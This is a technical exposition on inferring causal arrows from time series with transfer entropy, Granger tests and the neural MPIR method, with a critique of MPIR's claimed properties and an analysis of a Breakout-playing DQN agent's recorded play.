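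Filling in the missing frames by interpolation can add false arrows. A value interpolated between frames 0 and 4 already contains information from frame 4, so an effect can seem to come before its cause. In Alexandre and Finc's simulations, breathing influenced heart rate but not the reverse. A standard regression that put all signals on common time grids still drew heart rate → breathing in all 64 simulated recordings. Their own method, which uses each signal's original samples, drew it in 4%. When they applied that method to interpolated signals, it drew the reversed arrow in every recording.

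Even a record of every frame cannot separate two events that the game's code carries out in the same step, such as removing a brick and giving the reward for it. Both tests miss the link between them because neither event's past helps predict the other once the ball's path is known. If an analyst lets the tests use same-step values, they can detect the link but cannot show its direction, because the drop in the brick count and the reward each predict the other.

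### Noisy and rounded readings

In the earlier example, coin X keeps its face with probability 0.9, and coin Y copies it one step later. Transfer entropy was 0.469 bits from X to Y and zero from Y to X. Now suppose somebody misreads X on 10% of the steps but always reads Y correctly.

The last recorded face of X may then differ from its real face. Y_{t−1} shows the real face of X one step earlier, so it helps to spot misreadings and thus to predict the next recorded face. With one step of history, the false score Y → X rises from zero to 0.050 bits, and the true score X → Y drops from 0.469 to 0.211 bits. An accurately measured effect can therefore appear to influence its poorly measured cause.

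Rounding has a similar effect. If the record stores ball-x only to the nearest 20 units, a ball that moves 6 units per step stays at the same recorded position for three or four steps. A paddle position recorded to the exact unit helps predict where the ball is within that range, and so when its recorded position will change. Wu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reading positions directly from their own copy of the game. Someone who has to locate the ball in screen images can average out some of the errors by adding more past readings, but this again lengthens the history.

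### Columns that repeat each other

Redundant columns hide real arrows instead of adding false ones. The ball-chasing agent responds to the gap between ball and paddle, so an analyst might add a column for ball-x − paddle-x. Any two of the three columns then determine the third. Once the forecasters have paddle-x and the gap as inputs, ball-x adds no information about the action, and each of the other columns is redundant in the same way. All three arrows into the action therefore score zero, although the three columns together determine every button press. The linear Granger test misses them too, because leaving out one column does not worsen the regression.

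A series can also be predictable from its own past alone, like the regularly alternating units in Schreiber's ring, where transfer entropy was zero. A Breakout agent that makes no random moves could produce such a record if it got stuck repeating the same rally forever.

Deterministic game rules cause a further problem when the measurements are continuous. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* says that conditional mutual information is guaranteed to be well defined only if, loosely speaking, no continuous variable is an exact function of the others. A ball in free flight breaks this condition, because its last two positions determine its next one exactly. A program will still return a number, but it may depend more on rounding and the length of the record than on the game.

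The analyst can drop the surplus columns or test ball-x, paddle-x and the gap as one group. A group score would recover their influence on the action, but the analyst could not tell from it which of the three the agent uses.

### Joint effects: the exclusive-or critique

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, object to transfer entropy even when the record is perfect. Their example uses the exclusive-or, written ⊕, which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. X is a fair coin with a fresh toss at every step, and

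Y_t = X_{t−1} ⊕ Y_{t−1}.

The past of X alone gives no information about Y_t, because a 1 in X is equally likely to produce a 0 or a 1 in Y. The past of Y alone gives none either, but together the two pasts determine Y_t, providing 1 bit of information. Transfer entropy measures what X's past adds once Y's past is known, so T(X→Y) = 1 bit. But one could just as well start with X's past, and Y's past would then add the 1 bit. James and colleagues conclude that the two pasts provide the bit jointly and that it is a mistake to treat it as a flow out of X.

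The arrow X → Y is still correct, because flipping X would also flip the next value of Y. The objection is to how much influence the score attributes to X alone.

A variant with three series leads to missed arrows. If Z_t = X_{t−1} ⊕ Y_{t−1} and both X and Y are fair coins, the apparent transfer entropy, which conditions only on Z's own past, is zero from X and zero from Y. The complete transfer entropy, which also conditions on the other source, is 1 bit for each. It detects both arrows, but the two scores add up to 2 bits, although Z_t has only 1 bit of entropy.

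The ball-chasing agent behaves much like this. The complete scores of ball-x and paddle-x are nearly 1.5 bits each. They sum to about 3 bits, twice the entropy of the action, so it makes no sense to read the scores as shares of responsibility.

In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) compared the sum of the two apparent transfer entropies with the output's entropy for all 16 ways of computing one binary output from two binary inputs. The sum fell short by 1 bit for the exclusive-or and its negation, and by 0.19 bits for eight others, including AND and OR. It matched the output's entropy for the remaining six, in which at most one input matters. They then evolved small artificial brains to detect motion or locate sounds, and compared transfer entropy with the known wiring. Transfer entropy missed some connections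 and indicated some that did not exist, and the extent of the errors depended strongly on the task.

Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2025), in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, propose drawing a single arrow from the pair of inputs to the output. A variable gets its own arrow only if it is informative no matter which subset of the other variables one conditions on. That requires 32 checks per candidate arrow with six series, and over 500 million with 30. Their calculations also show that the amount of information depends on how often each input value occurs. If the second input of an exclusive-or is 1 on 80% of occasions instead of half, the first input alone carries 0.28 bits about the output instead of none, although the rule is the same. The information scores for a game-playing agent would likewise depend on which situations the agent encounters.

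### Columns with few values

Transfer entropy and mutual information must also be estimated from columns such as action and reward, in which most rows look alike. Suppose that in 10,000 steps the reward is zero 9,800 times and the action is NOOP 5,000 times. If action and reward are unrelated, 4,900 rows have both zero reward and NOOP, and each of those rows should contribute 0 bits to the mutual information.

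A nearest-neighbour estimator with k = 5 looks for the five closest rows and finds them at distance zero, along with thousands of others. If the program counts all the tied rows for each variable separately but still assumes that only five rows match on both, the contribution is

log₂[5 × 10,000 / (9,800 × 5,000)] = −9.9 bits.

If the estimator counts only rows strictly closer than the fifth neighbour, the count is zero and the same row contributes about +17 bits, so the result depends on how the code counts neighbours.

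*Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* replaces the 5 with the number of rows within that distance, here 4,900, so the contribution becomes log₂ 1 = 0. The method also treats two categories as either the same or different. Otherwise, if a record stored NOOP as 0, RIGHT as 2 and LEFT as 3, LEFT would be a closer neighbour of RIGHT than of NOOP. The method assumes independent samples, but successive steps of a game depend on each other. The distribution of its estimates around the true value is also unknown, so it has no ready-made significance test.

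### Slow series and many tests

The linear Granger test does have a standard significance test, but slow series can invalidate it. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, trace the problem to autocorrelation, the resemblance of a series to its own recent past. Two slow series that have nothing to do with each other can easily drift up together for a while, and a long record of them contains fewer independent observations than rows. For an ordinary correlation, the effective number is roughly

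T / [1 + 2 Σ r_X(u) r_Y(u)],

where T is the number of steps, r(u) is the correlation of a series with itself u steps earlier, and the sum runs over all lags u. For two unrelated coins that keep their faces with probability 0.9, a record of 45,000 steps is worth about 9,900 independent ones. If the probability is 0.99, it is worth only about 900.

A Granger test can draw false arrows between autocorrelated series even though it includes the target's own past. A regression on limited data leaves some autocorrelation in its residuals, and the usual tests ignore it. In simulations with unrelated series, Cliff and colleagues found false-positive rates of up to 100%. On brain scans, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% gave false positives in over 65% of cases for Granger causality and over 80% for mutual information. Filtering out the autocorrelation beforehand did not solve the problem and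 sometimes made it worse. A corrected test based on the effective sample size kept to the intended 5%, but it applies only to linear measures and to series whose statistical properties don't change over time.

Running more tests also produces more false arrows. Six series have 30 possible arrows, so a 5% error rate per test yields 1.5 false arrows on average if no real ones exist. Alexandre and Finc use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false arrows among those drawn below 5%. They call this figure approximate because tests on the same recording are not independent.

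### Agents that never met

Surrogate data seem to avoid these difficulties, and they require no formula for the distribution. The analyst shuffles the source series, recomputes the transfer entropy, and repeats this perhaps 200 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled copies score as high as the original, the analyst draws the arrow. But the shuffled copies must resemble the original in everything except the link.

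Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on agents that learn by trial and error in two games. In the first, a social dilemma, each agent decides every round whether to contribute to a common good. In the second, a coordination game, agents advance along a corridor and their payoff depends on how many arrive together. Each run lasted 12,000 rounds. The agents began by acting entirely at random and gradually reduced the share of random moves, reaching 2% at round 7,823.

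Each test pair combined agents from separate runs that had never played together, so neither could influence the other and any arrow between them was false. Each game had 2,000 pairs, with 20 ordered pairs for each of 100 random seeds. Transfer entropy with ordinary shuffling falsely detected influence in 100.00% of the pairs in the social dilemma and 99.95% in the coordination game.

A simplified example shows why. Two unrelated agents, A and B, each press a button half the time during the first half of training and never during the second. If B did not press it on the last step, that step could be in either half. But if A pressed it, the step must be in the first half, so B is more likely to press it next. Knowing A's last action therefore adds 0.069 bits of information about B's next action. Shuffling A's series over the whole run spreads its presses across both halves, so they no longer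 indicate which half a step is in. The shuffled copies score close to zero, which makes the original score stand out even though A never influenced B.

To analyse only play after the training period, Papadopoulos and Psannis dropped the first 8,000 rounds. False positives fell to 3.05% in the social dilemma but only to 11.8% in the coordination game, where 43% of the action series still failed a standard test for steady behaviour over time. They prefer to keep all rounds and shuffle the source only within blocks, here 32 blocks of 375 rounds. This gave false positive rates of 5.25% in the social dilemma and 5.50% in the coordination game, about what a 5% test should give. In the simplified example, the same method would shuffle A's presses within the first half only. The shuffled copies then also score 0.069 bits, so the original no longer stands out. They also tried conditioning on the block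 number, which gives the forecasters a rough measure of training progress.

The social dilemma had only one learning agent per run, against a fixed opponent, whereas the coordination game had four. When they put four learners into the social dilemma, none of the remedies was good enough:

| False positives | Social dilemma, 1 learner | Social dilemma, 4 learners | Coordination game, 4 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
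| Training period excluded | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffling within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Conditioning on training time | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

With four learners in the social dilemma, block shuffling has no advantage over excluding the training period, since the difference between 8.20% and 9.80% could be due to chance.

Several other fixes failed. Sliding the source along in time instead of shuffling it left the false-positive rates at 100% and 98.2%. The rate was also 100% when each agent had its own schedule for reducing random moves, and when the test conditioned on the actions of one or two further agents. The false arrows had a median score of 0.0119 bits, and a threshold high enough to remove them all would also have removed 21.7% of the real links in the social dilemma. A nearest-neighbour estimator in a game with continuous actions flagged 39 of 40 unrelated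 pairs.

A test could avoid false arrows simply by never drawing any. To rule this out, Papadopoulos and Psannis made one agent copy another's previous action on a fraction of the steps, then checked whether each test found the link. With copying on 4% of steps in the social dilemma, block shuffling detected 82.5% of the links, conditioning on training time 58.0%, and excluding the training period 48.5%. Shuffling over the whole run reported a link in 100% of cases at every link strength, even when there was no copying.

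Block shuffling can miss an influence that changes slowly. When the source was an agent whose behaviour changed gradually over the run, block shuffling found 43.17% of the real links, while excluding the training period found 57.50%. Block shuffling also fails if behaviour changes markedly within a block. In artificial series with fast drift, its false-positive rate rose to 31.75%.

### A finished agent and a shrinking wall

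Wu and colleagues recorded the Breakout agent after it had finished training, so the main source of drift in these experiments was absent. But drift can produce false arrows even without learning or an agent. Papadopoulos and Psannis showed this with random strings of zeros and ones. When the frequency of ones declined over time in both strings, they found false arrows in all 2,000 pairs. When the frequency stayed constant at the same overall average, they found them in 5.80% of pairs.

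The wall shrinks during each game of Breakout. As it thins, rewards may become rarer and the ball may take longer to return, leaving the agent more time to do nothing. Reward, ball-y and action could then all drift together over the game. Shuffling over the whole record would mix steps from full and nearly empty walls and destroy this shared drift. Excluding a period would not help, because the drift lasts the whole game. The nearest equivalent to block shuffling would be to shuffle only among steps with similar brick counts, but nobody has tested this on such a record.

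Conditioning on the brick count offers some protection. Conditioning on other agents' actions did not help in the experiments because a single action carries little information about the time, whereas the number of bricks left carries a lot, much like a block number. When both forecasters were given the block number and the shuffling still covered the whole run, false positives were 0.90% in the social dilemma and 2.85% in the coordination game. A complete transfer entropy that includes the brick count may therefore be safe, or even overcautious, for arrows between the other variables. It is not safe for arrows that start at the brick count, because the brick count is then the source being tested and is no longer given to both forecasters. If the agent's behaviour changes over a game for some unrecorded reason, a false bricks → action arrow can appear.

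Ranking the older measures by their raw scores without a significance test, as Wu and colleagues did, does not avoid the problem. In the social dilemma, including the training period raised the scores of unrelated pairs from about 0.00014 to 0.012 bits, and inflated scores move false arrows up the ranking. The optional threshold in MPIR, their neural method, also relies on copies shuffled over the whole record.

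## How the neural method works: learned noise on every input

The obvious neural version of a Granger test replaces the regressions with neural networks. For every possible arrow, it trains one network with the source's past and one without it, then compares their squared errors. Wu and colleagues started from this idea and found two faults in it.

Training starts from random weights, so different runs of the same network reach different solutions with different errors. In early trials, these errors varied widely. If a target has a variance of 1, a source that explains 1% of it lowers the squared error by 0.01. Comparing networks trained with and without that source cannot detect it when two runs of the same network differ by 0.02. The comparison also requires many networks. Each of N targets needs N − 1 networks with one source missing and at least one with all of them, for a total of at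 least N². That is at least 36 networks for six series and 900 for thirty.

### Noise instead of removal

Minimum Predictive Information Regularization (MPIR) adds random noise to every input instead of removing inputs, and it learns how much noise to add during training. An input with no noise is fully available to the network, and one with very large noise is effectively missing. One network therefore covers every combination of present, missing and partly available inputs, so the method needs only one network per series.

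Left to itself, training would always choose zero noise, because noise only makes predictions worse. MPIR therefore puts a price on information. Write X_j for the recent past of series j, η_j for the size of its noise, and ε_j for a fresh random draw from the bell curve with variance 1. The network f receives

X̃_j = X_j + η_j · ε_j

for every series j, including the target's own past. Training then minimises

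average of (target − f(X̃_1, …, X̃_N))² + λ · Σ_j I(X̃_j; X_j).

I(X̃_j; X_j) is the mutual information between the clean input and its noisy version, which measures how much of the input gets through the noise. Each unit of this information adds a penalty of λ. Adding noise to a useless input reduces the penalty without hurting accuracy, so its noise grows without limit. For a useful input, the noise grows until adding more would raise the squared error by more than it reduces the penalty. The information that still gets through at that point is the predictive strength, W.

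The exact mutual information is hard to compute at every training step, so Wu and colleagues use an upper bound. The information that gets through is the entropy of the noisy input minus the entropy of the noise. For a given variance, no distribution has more entropy than the Gaussian. If one treats every past value as Gaussian and as unrelated to the other past values, the result can be too high but never too low:

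I(X̃_j; X_j) ≤ ½ Σ log(1 + variance/noise²),

where the sum runs over the past values of series j. The second part of the objective becomes (λ/2) · Σ log(1 + variance/noise²), summed over all inputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The method uses the same bound to report W, and the bound can be far too high for a game record. A coin flip stored as 1 or −1 has a variance of 1 and can never carry more than 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, but with noise of size 0.1 the bound gives ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats. The bound also overcounts information in slow series. If the last three positions of a paddle are almost the same number, noise of size 0.1 on each lets through about ½ ln 301 = 2.85 nats, but the bound counts the same position three times and gives 6.92. The method therefore penalizes slow series and series with few values too heavily, which can remove weak arrows from them.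 It also inflates the scores of the strong arrows that survive.

### The algorithm and its settings

With the published settings, the method runs as follows.

1. Cut the record into examples. Each pairs the present value of every series with its recent past, which in the authors' synthetic tests means three steps. For Breakout they first rescale each series to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Make fake series. Pick half of the series at random (rounded up, and at least two) and shuffle their examples, so that each stretch of past stays intact but lands at the wrong moment. Add these to the inputs.
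3. Choose a target and start a new network with two hidden layers of 8 units. Each hidden unit passes positive values on unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.3. Give every input noise of size 0.01.
4. Train for 400 epochs, or passes through the data, with the price switched off, so that the network finds a reasonable prediction first.
5. Switch on the price, λ = 0.002, and continue to 30,000 epochs. The optimiser, Adam, adjusts the network's weights and the noise sizes together, with a learning rate of 0.0001.
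6. Compute W for every source, real and fake.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for each of the other targets.
8. If a threshold is needed, pool the scores of the fake series over all targets, find the value that 95% of them stay below, and set every smaller W to zero.

Each network is small, with 305 adjustable weights and 27 inputs, which are three past steps from each of six real series and three fake ones. All past steps of a series share one noise level, measured relative to the size of that series' fluctuations. Wu and colleagues also tried a separate level for each step and found similar performance.

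The threshold in step 8 is optional in their paper but an ordinary part of the algorithm in Wu's thesis. With six series the threshold is crude, because three fake series and six targets yield only 18 scores. The 95% mark therefore falls between the highest and second-highest scores, and one unlucky training run can move it a long way.

λ was chosen using a test with known answers. Artificial targets were added to the data, each a fixed weighted sum of one real series' past. The test compared the scores from the real series to the targets made from them with the scores from shuffled series to the same targets. A value of λ passed if the average shuffled score plus four standard deviations was below the average real score minus four standard deviations. Of the six values tried, from 0.001 to 0.05, only 0.001 and 0.002 passed. Every experiment, including Breakout, then used 0.002.

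The artificial targets contain no noise and depend linearly on a single source, so their causal links are about the easiest to find. Passing the test shows that λ is low enough for strong links, but it does not show whether λ suits the weak, tangled links in a game.

### One input: what W measures

A case with one input can be solved by hand. Let

target = b · x + noise,

where x is a single past value that follows the bell curve with variance 1. The network sees x blurred by noise of size η. The best prediction it can make leaves a squared error of b² · η²/(1 + η²), on top of the target's own noise, which nothing can remove. The information that gets through is I = ½ ln(1 + 1/η²). Rearranged, this means η²/(1 + η²) = exp(−2I), so apart from a constant the objective is

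b² · exp(−2I) + λI.

The first term falls as more information gets through and the second rises. They balance where 2b² · exp(−2I) = λ, which gives

I* = ½ ln(2b²/λ).

If 2b² is at most λ, even a small amount of information adds more to the objective than it removes, so I* is 0. The table gives the result for λ = 0.002. The last column covers a source with three past steps that share one noise level, where only one step matters and the three are unrelated to one another. The objective then penalizes information from all three steps, and I* becomes ½ ln(2b²/3λ) for each.

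| b | Noise size at the minimum | W, one past value | W, three past values with shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3.45 nats | 8.71 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.15 nats | 1.81 nats |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.46 nats | 0 |
| 0.03 | unlimited | 0 | 0 |

A real link can therefore get a score of exactly zero. If the target has a variance of 1, b² is the share of that variance that x explains. The method drops a single input that explains less than 0.1% of the variance, or 0.3% with three shared steps. More data would not restore the link, because the penalty is part of the objective.

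W measures information about the source, whereas transfer entropy measures information about the target. An input without memory that explains 1% of a target's variance has a transfer entropy of 0.005 nats but a W of 1.15. This difference is sometimes useful because W keeps weak links visible next to strong ones: a tenfold increase in b adds only 2.3 nats. But W also depends on λ, and halving λ adds 0.35 nats in this example. The squared error always rises slightly, here by λ/2 or 0.001, however strong the link is. W is therefore not quite the least information a source must provide "without compromising the prediction", as Wu and colleagues describe it. W can rank links from runs with the same λ, but its value can't be interpreted without knowing λ.

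### Inputs that can replace each other

Now let the record contain x twice, in two identical columns with separate noise. Write s₁ = 1/η₁² and s₂ = 1/η₂² for the precision of the two noisy versions. Because the network can average them, the prediction error depends only on the sum, s₁ + s₂. The information charge is

½ ln(1 + s₁) + ½ ln(1 + s₂) = ½ ln(1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂).

For a fixed sum, this is lowest when s₁s₂ = 0, so one column provides everything and the other nothing. With b = 1 and λ = 0.002, a single column provides 3.45 nats. If both columns contributed equally, the same accuracy would take 3.11 nats from each, or 6.22 in total.

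The objective therefore has two equally good minima, one for each column, and which one a run reaches depends on its random starting weights. Transfer entropy and the Granger tests would give zero to both columns. MPIR keeps one arrow, but the choice of column does not indicate which one matters.

The Breakout paddle is nearly such a duplicate, because it tracks the ball. Suppose the agent heads back towards the middle of the screen whenever the ball comes near a side wall. The ball's position prompts the move, but the paddle is near the wall at the same moments and predicts the action almost as well. For a target proportional to ball-x with b = 1, and a paddle whose correlation with the ball is 0.999, choosing the ball over the paddle improves the objective by only 0.002. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.985, a run that has settled on the paddle can't escape by small steps, because letting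 in a little information about the ball adds more to the penalty than it takes off the prediction error. The 400 epochs without a penalty reduce this danger, because the network begins with almost no noise on either column and can learn which is better. Repeating the training from different starting weights would expose an arbitrary choice, since the arrow would start at the ball in some runs and at the paddle in others. Wu and colleagues averaged over 50 starts in their tests on heart and breath rates.

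An agent that chases the ball produces the opposite result. It responds to the gap between ball and paddle, so neither column can replace the other. Suppose the target is proportional to the gap and the two positions have a correlation of 0.99. The gap is then a small difference between two large numbers, so the network needs precise values of both. Both arrows score 5.4 nats, well above the 3.45 nats of a single perfect predictor. The more closely the paddle follows the ball, the higher both scores are. If the analyst adds a column for the gap itself, that column scores 3.45 nats and the scores of ball-x and paddle-x drop to zero, even though the agent hasn't changed.

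### Three claimed properties

Wu and colleagues state three properties of W:

1. If two series are independent of each other, W between them is zero.
2. Rescaling or shifting an input does not change W.
3. W depends on the function that the network computes and not on the weights with which it computes it.

Properties 2 and 3 set MPIR apart from the common practice of penalizing large weights. If the ball's position is recorded in units ten times as large, a network needs weights ten times as large to make the same predictions, which raises the penalty. A network can also halve the weights of one layer and double those of the next, which lowers the penalty on the first layer without changing any prediction. Neither change affects the MPIR penalty. When an input is rescaled, rescaling its noise by the same factor lets through the same information.

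But Property 2 covers only the inputs. Multiplying the target by 10 multiplies its squared error by 100 while the penalty per nat stays the same, and in the one-input example W rises by 2.3 nats. Rescaling the Breakout series to variance 1 removes this problem as long as everyone follows the same convention.

Property 3 also requires a network that is flexible enough. This was tested on synthetic data with ten series, using seven network shapes that ranged from one hidden layer of 8 units to four layers of 16. The AUC-PR, which measures how well true arrows rank above false ones, stayed between 90.0% and 94.6%, and the smallest network scored lowest.

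Property 1 is false as stated. Its proof starts with a source j that is independent of the target, so the noisy version of j is independent of the target too. The next step, that j adds nothing to the prediction once the network has the other noisy inputs, does not follow, because a source that is useless alone can be useful in combination with others.

The exclusive-or of two coins, which neither coin predicts alone, is the standard example. One might object that coins fall outside the proof, which assumes continuous variables. So let x₁ and x₂ be independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let

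target = (x₁ + x₂) mod 1,

which means that one drops the whole-number part of the sum: 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Whatever x₁ is, the target is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two are independent. A network that has only one of the inputs can do no better than to guess 0.5 every time, with a squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. With noise of size 0.01 on both inputs, the error is about 0.008 and the information costs about 0.013, which makes 0.022 altogether. The minimum must therefore use both inputs, and both scores are above zero. Adding a little noise to the target, as the authors' setting requires, changes none of this.

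Ordinary sums can do the same. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data*, a survey of the field, describe a system in which X influences Z along two paths that cancel. X raises Y, Y raises Z, and X also lowers Z directly by the same amount. With time lags and all strengths set to 1, it reads

Y_t = X_{t−1} + noise, Z_t = Y_{t−1} − X_{t−2} + noise.

Substituting Y into the second equation makes X disappear, so X and Z are independent. But a network that predicts Z from Y also needs X to subtract the part of Y that the direct path cancels. If X and all the noises have a variance of 1, including X lowers the squared error by up to 0.5, while the few nats this takes add a penalty of about 0.01 at λ = 0.002. Gong and colleagues use the example to explain faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph and not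 a coincidence like this one. They add that nobody can test this assumption in practice.

Wu's thesis repeats the proof with the same step, so the gap remains. It would close under the stricter condition that the source is independent of the target and all the other inputs taken together. The source then cannot help predict the target in any combination with the other inputs, so W is zero. A shuffled series meets this condition because shuffling breaks its link with all the other variables.

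In both counterexamples the positive score is correct, because changing x₁ or X would change the target. The chasing agent is similar. Ball-x alone gives almost no information about its action, so if property 1 held in general, MPIR would have to miss or nearly miss that arrow. But when a cause is unrecorded, the same mechanism can produce false arrows. Suppose a recorded series C is the sum of two unrelated numbers from the previous step, a recorded X and an unrecorded V, and the target later depends on V alone. C is then a noisy measure of V, and subtracting X from it recovers V exactly. X therefore gets a positive score, although it is independent of the target and has no influence on it.

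The paper also interprets property 1 as showing that W can distinguish dependent series from independent ones. That would require the converse, that dependent series always score above zero, but the row for b = 0.03 in the table is a counterexample.

### Direct and indirect causes

An arrow is most useful when it marks a direct influence. Wu and colleagues argue that MPIR tends to find these, and they illustrate this with a chain of three variables, A, B and C. A is fresh random noise with variance 1 at each step. B copies A one step later and adds noise of variance 2. C copies B one step later and adds its own noise. To predict C, a network could use the latest value of B or the older value of A that went into it. B is the better predictor, and A adds nothing once the network has B. In their plot of the objective for λ = 1, the lowest point is where A's score is zero. At λ = 10, the penalty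 on information is so large that both scores are zero.

They warn that when λ is much smaller than 1, accuracy dominates the objective and its minimum may include A. Their λ of 0.002 is in that range, but their formula still gives A a score of zero in the chain. At this λ, B provides ½ ln(6/λ) = 4.0 nats and has almost no noise. Adding a little information about A would then lower the error at a rate of only about 0.0000002 per nat, while increasing the penalty by 0.002 per nat.

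Errors in the recorded values of B can raise the score of A → C, even though A acts on C only through B. Suppose these errors have a variance of 0.3, a tenth of B's own variance. The network can then no longer recover B exactly, however little noise training adds, and A helps to correct the errors. The score of A → C rises to about 1.4 nats.

The shuffled series don't protect against this. A shuffled series has no relation to the target, so a score above the threshold is evidence only that the original series is somehow related to the target. A direct arrow requires a relation beyond what the other series explain. A → C passes the threshold easily because A is related to C. A suitable comparison would need fake copies of A that keep its relation to B but lose any further relation to C, made for example by shuffling A among moments when B had similar values.

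The general argument for direct causes rests on the claim that a target's direct causes predict it with lower error than any other set of inputs. The paper's claim is slightly too strong, because adding a useless series to the direct causes leaves the error the same, as its own list of the error's properties includes. The penalty on information is what removes the useless series. The argument also requires three assumptions.

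The record must include every common cause. Gong and colleagues call this assumption causal sufficiency and also count it among those that nobody can test. The unrecorded V above shows what can happen when this assumption fails.

Every variable must contain real noise. If B copied A exactly, the latest value of B would be identical to the older value of A, and the choice between the direct and the indirect cause would be arbitrary. Much of Breakout lacks this noise, because the flight of the ball and the paddle's response to a button follow fixed rules.

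Finally, the method can detect a cause only if it changes the average value of the target, because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average. If the record stores NOOP as 0, FIRE as 1 and RIGHT as 2, an agent that always presses FIRE has the same average action as one that presses NOOP half the time and RIGHT the other half. A variable that switched the agent between these two habits would score zero, even though it would completely change the agent's behaviour.

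Even with all three assumptions, there is only an informal argument that, as λ is lowered from a very high value, the first input to score above zero is most likely a direct cause. In linear examples, the first is the input with the highest correlation with the target. Suppose ten series each copy a common driver with added noise of the same variance as the driver, and the target is the sum of the ten. The driver's correlation with the target is 0.95, while that of each direct cause is only 0.74, so the driver scores above zero first. At λ = 0.002, however, the ten direct causes do better than the driver. Using them reduces the objective to about 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the driver alone, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for the extra information. In this example, raising λ to get a sparser graph would produce a wrong arrow, from the driver to the target.

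Wu and colleagues present this as intuition, not a theorem. Their proofs assume unlimited data, and they leave open how many examples the method needs. They also write that the method is "not guaranteed to identify direct causal relations" and recommend treating its arrows as candidates for a researcher to investigate.

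## What each measure found in the Breakout agent's play

Wu and colleagues ran MPIR and six older measures on the same 45,000 steps of a trained agent's play, and compared the results with a causal graph they had drawn themselves. By their reading, MPIR found four correct arrows and no false ones, and none of the older measures did as well. This comparison depends on how the data represent the moment when the ball hits a brick, and on whether their graph describes the agent correctly.

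### The record and its gaps

The study's copy of Breakout was programmed in OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that gives learning programs a common interface to games. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN) with the image-processing layers of a 2015 DQN. Whenever the trained agent died, the game restarted. At the original console's 60 frames a second, 45,000 frames would last twelve and a half minutes.

Wu and colleagues mention six series but list only five: action, paddle-x, ball-y, number of bricks and reward. Wu's thesis also lists five, with ball-x in place of ball-y. Both ball positions appear in the results, so the series missing from the first list is almost certainly ball-x.

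Neither text specifies the number of past steps or the significance threshold for the Breakout analysis. Both refer to "the same procedure" as in the synthetic tests, which suggests three past steps per series and no threshold, since the synthetic tests didn't use one. The agent's exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, is also missing. If this rate was zero and every game began with the same serve, a record of 3,000-step games would consist of fifteen copies of one game. At a rate of 5%, the record would contain about 2,250 random moves, enough to make the games differ.

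The definition of reward is missing too. It could be the points on the screen, which depend on a brick's colour, or 1 for every brick, since DQN training usually reduces all positive rewards to 1. In the second case, the reward column repeats the brick column. It is also unclear whether "dies" means losing one ball or all five lives, so we can't tell how often the wall refilled.

These settings may be in the public code, which Wu published as tailintalent. According to its README, the repository includes the datasets, but the README gives none of the settings. It also lists only six methods, omitting kernel Granger.

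### The reference graph and the results

Wu and colleagues present each measure's scores as a heat map, in which each cell's shade shows the strength of one arrow. An eighth grid shows what they take to be the true graph. In that grid, dark cells mark the "true underlying causal chain", and light cells mark competing arrows that are indistinguishable from it in the data. They give the example of a brick hit, where the brick count falls and the reward arrives in the same step, so ball-y → bricks and ball-y → reward look alike.

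| Measure | Arrows they count as correct | Arrows they count as false |
|---|---|---|
| MPIR | ball-y → reward, bricks → reward, ball-x → action, ball-y → action | none |
| Mutual information | no direction; misses ball-y → bricks and bricks → reward | not listed |
| Transfer entropy | "a number", not listed | bricks → action, ball-y → ball-x |
| Kernel Granger | four, not listed | reward → ball-y, reward → bricks |
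| Elastic net | ball-y → action, ball-y → reward | none listed |
| Linear Granger | none that are useful | not listed |
| Causal influence | none that are useful | not listed |

Their explanation for the two arrows into the action is that the agent has to position itself according to both of the ball's coordinates to keep the ball from falling past it.

The paper's text mentions no arrow to or from the paddle. Action → paddle-x is the most certain influence in the game, so it would have been a natural check on every measure. An arrow from paddle-x to the action would be just as informative. If the agent chases the ball, MPIR should give ball-x and paddle-x similar, high scores. If only ball-x scored highly, either the agent was not chasing the ball or MPIR missed the paddle's influence on its actions.

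### Why rare events divide the measures

Many of the differences in the table involve reward and bricks, two columns that hardly change from one step to the next. Suppose the agent breaks a brick on 2% of steps, each brick is worth one point, and the brick count falls steadily by 60 over a game of 3,000 steps. The explanations below are interpretations based on these invented numbers, not findings of the study.

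Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable. A reward that arrives on 2% of steps has an entropy of

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 = 0.14 bits,

so no link with reward can score higher than that. The link between ball-x and paddle-x can be far stronger. If the ball's position narrows the paddle's down to a tenth of the screen, it provides log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. In a heat map that has to show both, even a perfect predictor of reward would look almost blank. This may be why mutual information "misses" the links with reward. Transfer entropy into reward has the same ceiling.

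MPIR's score, which measures information about the source, has no such ceiling. The method also rescales reward to a variance of 1, which turns each brick hit into a spike about 7 standard deviations high, so failing to predict a hit produces a large prediction error. Suppose the ball's height and direction of flight narrow the possible moments for a hit to 4% of steps, and half of those steps bring a reward. Knowing the height and direction then removes about half of the reward's variance, far more than the minimum for MPIR to keep an arrow. That fits the "prominent" arrow ball-y → reward.

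Elastic net also finds this arrow, without a neural network. Rewards come when the ball is high, so even a linear function of the ball's height explains about 6% of the reward's variance in the invented record.

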